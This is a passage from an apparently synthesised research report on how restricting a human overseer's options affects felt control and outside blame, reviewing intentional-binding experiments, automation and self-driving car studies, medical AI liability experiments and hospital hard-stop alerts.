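The drone experiment relied on participants' reports of how much control they felt. Such reports can mislead because people may want to make a good impression or may not know exactly what they felt. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure of the **sense of agency**, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects.

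Laboratory studies of felt control try to measure the sense of agency, which is the feeling of having made something happen. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) gives the example of a light switch. Someone who presses the switch usually feels that she made the light come on. If she has to judge when she pressed it and when the light came on, she tends to place the two events closer together in time than they were. Patrick Haggard and two colleagues reported this effect in 2002 and called it **intentional binding**. Many researchers treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

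### Measuring binding, and what it measures

In the clock method, a participant watches a hand that circles a clock face about every 2.5 seconds. She presses a button when she likes and a tone follows. She then reports where the hand was when she pressed or, in other trials, when the tone sounded. In baseline trials, only one of the two events happens. Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, used this method with a delay of 200 milliseconds between press and tone. When participants could press any of seven buttons, the calculation went as follows:

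- Participants placed a press with no tone 58 ms too early on average, and a press followed by a tone only 11 ms too early. The tone therefore shifted the perceived press 47 ms later.
- They placed a tone on its own 117 ms too early, and a tone that followed their press 138 ms too early. The press therefore shifted the perceived tone about 20 ms earlier.
- The two shifts add up to 67 ms of binding.

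Other researchers ask participants to estimate the delay between action and effect, and treat shorter estimates as a sign of stronger binding. This method is quicker and suits more complicated tasks, but it can't show which of the two events seemed to shift in time.

Early results suggested that binding depends on intention. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes how Haggard's team made people move involuntarily with a magnetic pulse to the brain, and the movement and its effect then seemed further apart. But in a 2019 study by Suzuki and colleagues, people who watched a recording of a hand pressing a virtual button underestimated the delay as much as people who pressed it themselves.

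In *Intentional Binding*, Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) object that many studies compare people who press a button with people who only watch, although moving can itself distort the perception of time. They first reproduced the usual effect with 40 participants. In a second experiment, participants pressed a key in both conditions and then saw a symbol change colour. In one condition, the symbol changed only after the press. In the other, it had been changing all along, so the change seemed likely to have happened anyway. Participants felt responsible for the change only in the first condition, but their time judgments no longer differed between the two. Gutzeit and colleagues suspect that people perceive any events that seem to belong together as closer in time.

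Binding may also change for reasons unrelated to how much control people feel. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports that binding weakens as people learn a task, although better performance generally goes with stronger self-reported agency. A trainee overseer's binding might therefore fall while her confidence grows. Binding alone is weak evidence about felt control, but it is more convincing when people's ratings of their own control change in the same direction.

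### More buttons that all do the same thing

Barlas and Obhi analysed data from 23 students, who had one, three or seven buttons available in different parts of the experiment. Every button produced the same tone, so the students' choice did not affect the outcome. Average binding still rose with the number of buttons, from 12 ms with one to 30 ms with three and 67 ms with seven.

The evidence for this increase is weak. Only the difference between seven buttons and one was statistically significant, and only in a one-tailed test, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction. The difference would have narrowly missed significance in an ordinary two-tailed test. The effect was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations of the differences between the two conditions.

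The two parts of the measure also behaved differently. The tone shifted towards the press by 24 ms with three buttons and 20 ms with seven, but slightly away from it with one. The press shifted by 23 ms with one button, 6 ms with three and 47 ms with seven. The smooth overall increase is the sum of these two uneven patterns. When a tone followed, participants placed their press 11 to 13 ms too early however many buttons they had. The differences in the press shift therefore came from the baseline trials, in which the press had no effect. It is unclear why these trials would reflect how much control people felt over a tone.

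Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, provide better evidence because they also asked people how much control they felt. Their 22 participants had between one and four arrow keys available, in random order. After each press, an arrowhead appeared on the screen, pointing in the same direction as the key half the time, at random. Participants estimated the delay between the press and the arrowhead in one part of the experiment and rated their control from 1 to 6 in another.

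| Keys available | Estimated delay | Rated control |
|---|---|---|
| One | 432 ms | 3.32 |
| Two | 419 ms | 3.50 |
| Three | 413 ms | 3.70 |
| Four | 407 ms | 3.87 |

The true delays averaged 300 ms, so participants overestimated them throughout, and stronger binding here only means that they overestimated less. The effect sizes, given as partial eta squared, were 0.22 for the delay estimates and 0.19 for the ratings. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation associated with the number of keys, after removing variation that other factors explain. Because every participant tried every condition, this also removes stable differences between people. That tends to make the values higher than the shares in the drone experiment, so the two can't be compared directly.

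Control ratings and binding agree less well than the table suggests. Barlas and Kopp collected delay estimates, the measure of binding, at delays of 100, 300 and 500 ms, but they collected control ratings only at 100 ms. At that delay, the ratings rose with the number of keys, but the number of keys had no significant effect on binding.

Participants' sense of control depended more on whether the arrowhead matched their key than on how many keys they had. They rated their control at 4.40 when it matched and 2.80 when it did not, about three times the difference between having four keys and having one. An overseer whose drone reliably flies left when she clicks "fly left" may well feel more in control with two buttons than with six that work erratically.

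In *The effects of freedom of choice in action selection*, Barlas, Hockley and Obhi (2017) had already found that both binding and control ratings rose as the number of options increased, up to four. Their participants also reported less mental effort when they chose freely than when they followed an instruction, although they took longer to respond. In the drone experiment, by contrast, people with four or six buttons reported a higher task load than people with one. The results probably differ because participants in the laboratory could not make a wrong choice.

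### Less felt control without less binding

Antusch, Custers and colleagues (2021), in *Intentional action and limitation of personal autonomy*, reached a different result in three experiments with the clock method. Participants had full, partial or no freedom to decide which key to press and when. Binding was moderate to strong in all cases, and the researchers found no evidence that the restrictions affected it. However, the restrictions significantly reduced how much control participants said they had.

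Three experiments that found no effect on binding can't prove that none exists, but they are stronger evidence than one borderline result from the same method. Participants probably didn't miss the restrictions, since their ratings of control fell. Across these studies, restriction lowered ratings of control more reliably than it changed binding.

Most of these experiments don't vary choosing an action separately from performing it. *Choosing, Doing, and Controlling* (Borhani, Beck and Haggard, 2017) did, using outcomes that people care about, namely a stronger or weaker dose of painful heat or of mild electrical stimulation. Participants either chose the level or followed an instruction, and either made the movement themselves or had their hand moved for them. The paper reports that both choosing and moving strengthened the binding of the outcome. Free choice also made the stronger stimulation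 feel less intense, but only if participants made the movement themselves.

These participants had a real choice, unlike those who heard the same tone whichever of seven buttons they pressed. A drone overseer left with one working button still makes the movement but has lost most of the choice. If both movement and choice contribute to the sense of agency, she should feel less control than before, but still some.

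### When automation takes over step by step

Binding and ratings changed together in a more realistic task. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) had 13 people with no particular flying expertise supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its route, a new heading had to be chosen, entered with a scroll wheel and engaged with a button. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the second, the software chose the heading and the participant entered and engaged it. At the third, the participant only pressed the button, and at the highest, the participant only watched.

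At each step, participants judged the delay between the command and its result to be longer and rated their own role in causing the manoeuvre lower. Both effects were very large (0.69 for the delay and 0.79 for the ratings). The step from choosing a heading to entering the software's heading is the closest to a hard block that leaves one option, because participants still performed the action but no longer decided what it would be.

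Workload alone could have produced some of the apparent binding in the delay estimates. Participants had more to do when they chose and entered the heading themselves, and busy people may pay less attention to the passage of time and so judge a delay to be shorter. At the highest level participants pressed nothing, which brings back the problem of comparing people who act with people who watch.

Berberian and colleagues also report an average correlation of −0.84 between each participant's delay estimates and ratings across the four levels. The strength of this correlation is less informative than it seems, because any two quantities that change steadily over four steps will correlate strongly. It also doesn't show that people with stronger binding feel more in control than other people at the same level of automation.

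Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, asked whether people who feel less control also behave differently. In one of their experiments, 43 students each inflated 120 balloons on a screen. They earned a little for each pump and lost the earnings from a balloon if it burst. The computer did the pumping, ten times a second, and the student could stop it at any moment. Only the way the pumping started varied:

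| How the pumping started | Rated control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| The computer started it | 3.77 |
| The student pressed a named key when told to | 4.10 |
| The student pressed a named key at any time | 4.58 |
| The student pressed any key at any time | 5.12 |

The effect size was 0.39. How the pumping started had no influence on when the balloon would burst, and the students could always stop it, but their ratings of their control over the inflation still rose by 1.35 points. The largest increase, 0.54 points, came from letting them press any key instead of a named one, although all the keys did the same thing. This supports the worry that a company could make overseers feel more in control with buttons that change nothing. The students weren't necessarily confused, though, because the question asked about control of the inflation, which includes starting it.

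Students took slightly fewer risks when the computer started the pumping. On balloons that didn't burst, they then stopped after an average of 20.5 pumps, compared with 21.7 when they pressed an assigned key at a time of their choice. Letting them choose the key as well made no significant further difference. Chen and Zhang conclude that the loss of felt control fully explains the greater caution. But students rated their control after each balloon, and someone who has just stopped a large balloon before it burst may feel more in control because of it. The analysis also treated balloons inflated by the same student as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

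Taking less risk is not always safer or better. The balloons burst between the 10th and the 64th pump. If every point in that range was equally likely, the best plan was to stop at 32, so most students were probably already too cautious. The drone's overseer might be too cautious in a similar way if she landed at every alarm, even over a busy road. The difference of about one pump is too small to support a prediction that she would.

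Help from software doesn't always reduce felt control. In another experiment with 51 students, the computer sometimes displayed a warning when the balloon was about halfway to its bursting point. Students rated their control at 3.46 when the warning appeared for 20% of balloons and 3.91 when it appeared for 80%. The warning informed the students but left the decision to them. A soft block may do the same if the overseer has time to read it.

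### Telling a computer what to do

An overseer who clicks "fly left" is instructing software to steer the drone. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, tested this arrangement in two online experiments. In the second, with 47 participants in the analysis, a key press made the computer say "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen then moved that way to win or lose points. In one condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

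Participants showed binding between their key press and the computer's voice but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Being able to choose the direction made no difference to either. It did affect their ratings of whether they had caused the movement. They mostly said they had if they chose the direction and mostly said they had not if the computer chose it, whether they won or lost points.

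The missing binding needs some caution because Didion and colleagues analysed the errors in people's estimates after adjusting for the length of the delay, rather than the raw errors. The adjusted errors average about zero over all the estimates, so if they are below zero for one delay, they must be above zero for another. The analysis shows that people judged the delay before the voice to be relatively short, but it is much weaker evidence that they felt no agency over the movement. Didion and colleagues mention that the raw errors showed a similar pattern in their first experiment.

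The ratings are more useful for judging restrictions. Participants who could choose the direction went for the points in more than 99% of cases, so only one of their two options was sensible. They still felt they had caused the result. An overseer may feel the same about a list with one good option and one absurd one, even if the software has practically made the decision. Didion and colleagues recommend designs that slow people down and make them think about their responsibility, although a drone's overseer with seven seconds to act could only do that thinking before or after the emergency.

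### A gradual decline or a sudden drop

In several of these studies, ratings of control fell gradually as the number of options decreased. In Barlas and Kopp's experiment, each additional key raised the ratings by nearly the same amount, between 0.17 and 0.20 points. The entropy measure of responsibility would predict half of the increase between one key and two, but 22 participants are too few to distinguish that pattern from equal steps. In Douer and Meyer's experiments with an alarm, felt responsibility also rose with the theoretical share of responsibility. In the drone experiment, however, felt responsibility and felt autonomy were clearly lower only when participants had a single option.

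The design of the experiments may explain much of this contrast. Barlas and Kopp's participants had one, two, three or four keys in turn, so they could compare each situation with the one before and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Each drone participant had the same number of buttons for the whole session and could only judge whether that number felt like enough. Losing a button that would have crashed the drone also matters less than losing one of four equally good keys.

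If this is right, how a filter works could matter as much as how strict it is. An overseer whose filter leaves four buttons at one alarm and two at the next will notice the change, as the laboratory participants could. An overseer who has only ever had two may not miss the others, provided the two usually include one she wants.

The automation experiments can't settle the question, because their steps removed different parts of the task. *The impact of restricting 'what', 'when' and 'how' decisions on experienced agency* (Vernhout, Marien and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. In that study, 150 people rated everyday situations, such as planning a holiday, in which an institution decided what the person would do, when, how, or some combination of these. Ratings fell with each added restriction, by about 1.9 points out of 7 for "what", 1.6 for "how" and 1.4 for "when". Taking away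 the decision to land or keep flying would therefore probably bother an overseer more than taking away the choice of where to land.

### Feeling in control and feeling responsible

Vernhout and colleagues averaged four questions, about freedom of choice, control, restricted autonomy and responsibility for failure, into a single score. They justified this by the strong correlations between the answers (0.61 to 0.94). Gutzeit, Forster and colleagues, in *Explicit Sense of Agency Ratings Capture Distinct Constructs*, found only moderate correlations between control, predictability and responsibility. Their participants chose between two pie charts, or received one without a choice, and hoped a random draw would land on a particular colour. The researchers varied the freedom to choose separately from the number of possible colours and their probabilities. Ratings of responsibility varied the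 most and depended the least on these features.

The two results are compatible. In the everyday situations, every restriction took away both freedom and control, so the ratings had to fall together. With the pie charts, people could have a choice with an unpredictable result, or a nearly certain result without a choice, so the ratings could differ.

Overseers often face a similar mixture of choice and predictability. An overseer with two working buttons in thick fog has a choice but little idea of what will follow, while one with a single button and an excellent filter can be almost sure that the drone will land safely. The two might report similar levels of control but quite different levels of responsibility. An employer who wants overseers to feel answerable for crashes therefore has to ask about responsibility directly, and should expect answers to differ widely even among people with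 the same buttons.

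## How other people assign blame to a constrained overseer

An overseer who feels blameless after a crash may still lose her job over it. Her employer, journalists and possibly a jury will also judge her, and they often know less than she did about which controls worked.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term for people who are wrongly blamed when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human protects the machine and the less visible people who designed and managed it. Elish adds that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

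One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted.

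Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. An Associated Press report on the regulator's findings mentioned the badly designed control room only at the end. The presidential commission on the accident found problems throughout the organisation, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse, but objects that this account leaves out the designers of the control room and the managers who kept the reactor running although the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks.

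The operators had enough options but lacked the information to choose well among them, so the epistemic condition is in doubt rather than the causal one. A hard block on switching off the pumps might have saved the reactor. An overseer whose filter has removed the only safe action has a better excuse than they had. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is or whether people would accept that excuse. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by describing the same accident to many people and changing one detail at a time.

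### When a driver and a car are both at fault

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people in the United States to judge crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. In the first of their three studies, 786 people read about a car with two drivers. The main driver steers, and the second watches and intervenes if the main driver makes a mistake. Each could be a human or a machine.

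Each participant read two stories. In one, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver does nothing, so both are at fault. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The table gives the averages of the two ratings.

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
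| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

A human gets about the same rating with a machine partner as with a human one, so she doesn't absorb the extra blame that the term "moral crumple zone" suggests. But the machine's rating falls from about 68 to between 53 and 57 when it shares control with a human, so less blame is assigned overall, which benefits the car's manufacturer. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars.

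In the other story, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. When a machine overrode a human in this way, participants rated the machine at 84 and the human at 19. This suggests that observers can recognise when software has taken a decision away from a human, and that they don't always blame the nearest person.

The driver in that story had visibly chosen the right course, however, which an overseer can't do if the correct button is greyed out. If she clicks "land immediately" because nothing else works, she will look in the log like a second driver who went along with the mistake. A designer could partly protect her by having the system record any click on a blocked button without carrying out the request. Investigators would then know that she had wanted to fly left.

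People may not always blame machines less than humans. In the third study by Awad and colleagues, drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and participants no longer rated humans and machines differently. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which people blamed whoever had violated a norm, whether human or machine. In the third of these, more blame for one agent meant less for the other, again regardless of which was human. The blame an overseer can expect therefore depends on which norm people think she violated. If they think her job was to step in, they may blame her for every crash in which she did not.

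### Blame for failing to take over

An overseer may have working controls but too little time to use them. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people with driving licences, of whom 12 failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose car has been driving itself without trouble for a long time. The car then encounters a situation it can't handle and signals for Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes.

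In one version, Robyn had been paying full attention. In the others, Robyn was looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated how aware Robyn would be of the situation and how able to take control. They then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were for the crash.

Participants held Robyn mainly responsible. The statistical model's estimate of Robyn's rating was about 78, with the manufacturer about 56 points lower and the car about 65 points lower. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to take over, but they did not hold such a driver less responsible. It also made no difference whether Robyn had chosen to read the news or had drifted off unintentionally.

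The results don't rule out that people made a small allowance for a driver's reduced ability. In the model, each extra point of perceived ability adds 0.07 points of responsibility, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.23. Even at the top of that range, a driver who seemed 50 points less able would be rated only about 12 points less responsible. Beckers and colleagues argue that responsibility should match the driver's ability to control the car, and these ratings fall far short of that.

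Many participants said that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have known it needed supervision, and some mentioned the manual. They were blaming Robyn for an earlier failure, as one might blame the gym worker who threw away the treadmill's booklet. Such blame is fair only if a normal person could have stayed alert, and Beckers and colleagues point out that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods.

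The paper's full title refers to crashes that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid", but the stories did not say that Robyn couldn't have avoided this one. Participants also weren't told how badly people cope with sudden requests to take over, and most rarely or never drove such cars. They might have been more lenient with that information, so the study shows how people judge without expert advice.

People seem to shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer when the driver has no steering wheel, pedals or button to override it, according to several studies cited by Beckers and colleagues. The second study by Awad and colleagues, with 779 participants, suggests how large this shift is. When nobody prevented the crash, the human's average rating was 76 in an ordinary car, 70 as the second driver of an automated car, and 33 as a passenger in a fully autonomous car.

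A supervising driver was thus blamed nearly as much as someone who had driven the whole way, and more than twice as much as the passenger. But the passenger has neither controls nor a duty to watch the road, and either difference could explain the lower rating. The drone's overseer with a single useless button has the duty but no control, which places her somewhere between the supervising driver and the passenger.

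### An override on the record

Doctors who receive advice from software can usually go against it, but they leave a record when they do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied how jurors might judge them. They recruited a representative sample of US adults and analysed 1,356 answers, after excluding about a third, mostly from people who had failed comprehension questions. (The results held with everyone included.)

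In the story, an AI system recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the patient comes to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. German courts usually rely on independent medical experts rather than juries, so the doctors' views matter there. The averages in both studies were as follows (the paper prints one of the doctors' figures as 60.07, presumably a misprint for 6.07):

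| Participants | Standard dose, as advised | Standard dose, against advice | Unusual dose, as advised | Unusual dose, against advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Both papers mainly compare doctors who accepted a recommendation with doctors who rejected the same one, but those doctors also gave different doses. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the penalty for going against the software. In 2020 that penalty was 1.22 points for either dose, nearly twice the 0.68-point penalty for giving the unusual dose. In the later US sample, it was only 0.42 points. Americans may have become less impressed by AI advice, though the two samples may also have differed in other ways. In the German samples, the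 penalty for going against the software was statistically significant for only one of the two doses.

Radiologists can face a similar penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. Bernstein suggests that this could be worse for the radiologist than missing it without any AI. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants were more lenient if the researchers told them the AI's error rates.

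The same team later asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed after an AI system flagged the scan as abnormal. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault after a single reading of the scan, done once the AI had flagged it, and 53% did so after two readings. The mistake was the same in both versions, so the jurors gave credit for visible care. An overseer with seven seconds to act has no time to show that care by checking twice.

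These results suggest how people would treat an overseer with a soft block. If she clicks "fly lower", dismisses a warning about the wind and crashes the drone, the log shows the warning and when she ignored it. A hard block would leave no such evidence against her, because the button wouldn't work. If she obeys the software and the drone crashes anyway, she can at least argue that she followed its advice, which many of the mock jurors treated as a partial excuse.

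Fear of that record could discourage the overrides that justify a soft block. In the earlier example with 85% coverage, the soft block did better than the hard one only because the overseer corrected some of the filter's mistakes. If she never dared to override, it would do no better, and an investigator could still ask why she hadn't used the override. Awad and colleagues similarly worry that drivers might learn to leave a car's mistakes uncorrected so that the blame stays with the car. An employer could reduce the problem by recording how often the filter is wrong and showing the figures to whoever judges the overseer.

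### Willing and unwilling action under constraint

How much a hard block protects an overseer from blame depends on how readily observers excuse people who had no alternative. Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005) tested this in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, using a story in which Bill discovers that his friend Frank is having an affair with Bill's wife. On the flight home, hijackers hand Bill a pistol and order him to shoot Frank, and he does.

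In some versions Bill wants to kill Frank, and the researchers call him "identified" with the act. In others he has accepted the affair and is horrified by the order. The pressure on him also varies. In one version there are three distracted hijackers and troops outside, so resistance might work. In another, eight hijackers threaten to kill Bill, Frank and ten other passengers if he refuses. In a third, a drug makes Bill's hand obey the hijackers regardless of what he wants.

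The first experiment used 72 students and the first two levels of pressure. The second used 48 students and added the drug. They rated Bill's responsibility for Frank's death from 1 to 7:

| Bill's attitude | Resistance might work | Refusal would cost more lives | Drug controls his hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Does not want to | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

In a separate experiment, Bill scored 6.44 when he shot Frank without any pressure from hijackers. Observers therefore make considerable allowance for constraint, but they also consider the person's attitude. Bill scored higher when he was willing but could hardly refuse than when he was unwilling but might have resisted.

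Woolfolk and colleagues relate this to Frankfurt's view that people can be responsible even when they have no alternative. The drug story tests his argument only imperfectly, because the drug moves Bill's hand, whereas in Frankfurt's example Black never has to interfere with Jones. The second experiment had only about eight students per version, so the one-point difference under the drug is uncertain. The evidence that attitude matters is stronger for the two lower levels of pressure, which both experiments included.

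Students also assigned more responsibility to the hijackers as the pressure on Bill increased. Observers may be less willing to shift blame from a constrained overseer to the engineers who built and installed her filter, desirable as that would be, because the engineers meant well and were nowhere near the crash, whereas hijackers are obvious wrongdoers.

The students also knew exactly what pressure Bill was under and how he felt about it, but people who judge an overseer may never hear about the greyed-out buttons. Since the log doesn't record her motives, they may guess them from, say, a complaint she once made about long shifts. Even when the constraint is obvious, observers don't always allow for it. Woolfolk and colleagues describe older experiments in which people inferred someone's character from behaviour that was plainly forced, though later research suggests this tendency is less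 widespread than it first seemed.

### Blame for an overseer with fewer buttons

None of these experiments varies how many options an overseer has and then asks outsiders how much they blame her. McManus and Rutchick come closest in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, where varying a self-driving car's features changed how responsible people held its owner for a deadly crash. In McManus, Mesick and Rutchick's *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, people shifted blame to others as human drivers and soldiers became less involved in the harm. Both results suggest that losing control can reduce a person's blame, but a self-driving car's owner hands over the whole task, whereas an overseer keeps part of it.

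Indirect evidence suggests that observers probably care less about how many buttons the overseer had than about whether she seemed able to intervene and whether intervening was her job. If so, they would blame an overseer with two working buttons about as much as one with six, even if both of the two buttons led to a crash, unless somebody explained that to them. They might blame her less if she had only one button, because the lack of choice is then easy to see. But they might still blame her to some extent, because she had a duty to watch the drone and she did click the button.

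Researchers could test how limited options affect blame by asking people to judge the overseer in the same drone crash with one, two or six working buttons. They would also need to vary whether any button could have saved the drone, and whether the story mentions the blocked buttons. If people blamed the overseer less only when the story mentioned the blocked buttons, an overseer's reputation could depend on whether the operator's log records which buttons the filter had disabled.

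In the drone experiment, people with one button felt less responsible for the unavoidable crash than people with more buttons. Faas and colleagues did not ask outsiders to judge the same crash, so we don't know whether outsiders would also assign less blame to the people with one button. If they wouldn't, the overseer would be blamed for a crash she didn't feel responsible for and couldn't have prevented. Dismissing her would not make the next flight safer, because her replacement would work with the same filter.

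The overseer and the people judging her can also agree and both be wrong. Observers who saw six working buttons would probably have held her responsible for that crash, just as the participants with six buttons held themselves responsible. If an overseer accepts blame, that is therefore only weak evidence that she deserves it, and an investigator has to find out what each button would have done.

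## Hard blocks in hospitals and a bank

The drone filter never greyed out the right button before the final, unwinnable round, and the drones were simulated, so crashes hurt nobody. Hospitals have blocked orders that trained staff placed for real patients, under rules that are sometimes wrong, so their studies can show the harm a mistaken restriction does. But hospitals usually switch an alert on for everybody at once, which means researchers have to compare the months before with the months after. The studies mostly measure orders, infections and money, and researchers seldom ask doctors how much control they feel they have.

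### Getting past the alert

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record, including allergies, other drugs and kidney function. If it finds a conflict, it shows an alert. A soft stop lets the doctor go ahead after giving a reason, usually picked from a list. A hard stop either blocks the order completely or requires the doctor to reach a third party, such as a pharmacist, who can override the alert.

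Hard stops are rare, even for the most dangerous drug combinations. The reasons doctors give for overriding soft stops are often not very informative. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* found 177 different reasons across ten sites, whose lists ranged from 3 to 100 reasons. Three kinds of reason accounted for 78% of overrides: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. A doctor who picks the first still has to follow through, for example by ordering a blood test, and the recorded reason doesn't show whether she did.

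### A block that met its target and delayed treatment

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this was one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". The case for a hard block is therefore as strong for this pair as for any other.

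In August 2006, Strom and colleagues began a randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia. Nearly all of them were resident physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners. According to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*, when someone in the intervention group placed an order that would combine the two drugs, the software displayed a message that it could not process the order because of a significant potential interaction. The clinician could get past the block by entering in the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by leaving the software and phoning the pharmacist.

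Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it only by a deliberately inconvenient method. In this report's terms, it is a demanding soft block. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. In the intervention group, this happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The true difference between the two systems may be smaller. If a pharmacist phoned a control doctor after half an hour and persuaded her to cancel the order, her response would still have counted as undesired.

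The university's ethics board stopped the trial early, in February 2007, because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two got the antibiotic late and two got warfarin late. These delays are examples of counterfactual harm if the patients' doctors would have ordered the right drug without the block.

Before the trial, according to HealthExec, the board's members thought the alert so obviously useful that withholding it from the control group might be unethical. They let the trial go ahead only if somebody monitored it for harm, and the monitoring revealed the delays in the intervention group. Most hospitals that install an alert have no control group and no ethics board watching for delays, so they could easily miss four such patients among hundreds of alerts.

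Accounts differ on whether the delays did lasting damage. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients was harmed, and *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) classes the consequences as not detrimental. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". He may have counted the delay itself as the injury. The hospitals abandoned the alert and went back to having pharmacists phone, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

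If the intervention group had responded like the control group, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have ended in a desired response instead of 111. The alert therefore stopped roughly 85 extra orders and delayed treatment for four patients, or about one patient for every 21 orders. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the ten-minute measure doesn't capture.

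The measure can also count harm as success. If a doctor gave up on a drug that her patient urgently needed, her response would have counted as "desired" because she didn't reorder the drug. A hospital that judged the alert only by this measure would have seen a fourfold improvement, which might have included some of the patients whose treatment was delayed.

The two ways past the alert help to explain why being able to override it didn't protect everyone. Its designers had foreseen one good reason for combining the drugs, preventing pneumonia, and a doctor with that reason could type it in. A doctor who needed the antibiotic to treat an infection had to make a phone call. Bell and colleagues quote a description of the warfarin cases as "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation", which suggests that nobody had decided those patients should go without it. It is hard to say who was responsible for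 such a lapse, because the doctor could have phoned but the designers had deliberately made phoning inconvenient.

Strom estimated that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs at the hospitals after the trial, and said this was sometimes warranted, for instance in patients with HIV. A rule that is right for most patients can therefore be wrong for many others, and the doctor is more likely than the software to identify them correctly.

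### Do hard stops do better than soft ones?

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises and quotes their results. Of 15 studies that looked at how hospitals delivered care, 11 found an improvement in whatever the alert was meant to change. Half of the studies that looked at patients' health found an improvement. For example, hard stops led to fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

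Only four of the studies compared a hard stop with a soft one, and three of them favoured the hard stop. In the fourth, which concerned doctors renewing orders to keep patients in restraints, both kinds of alert did better than no alert, and neither did better than the other. No study compared how often the two kinds led to adverse events. The evidence for hard stops was therefore mainly that they got doctors to comply, which the alert in Strom's trial also did.

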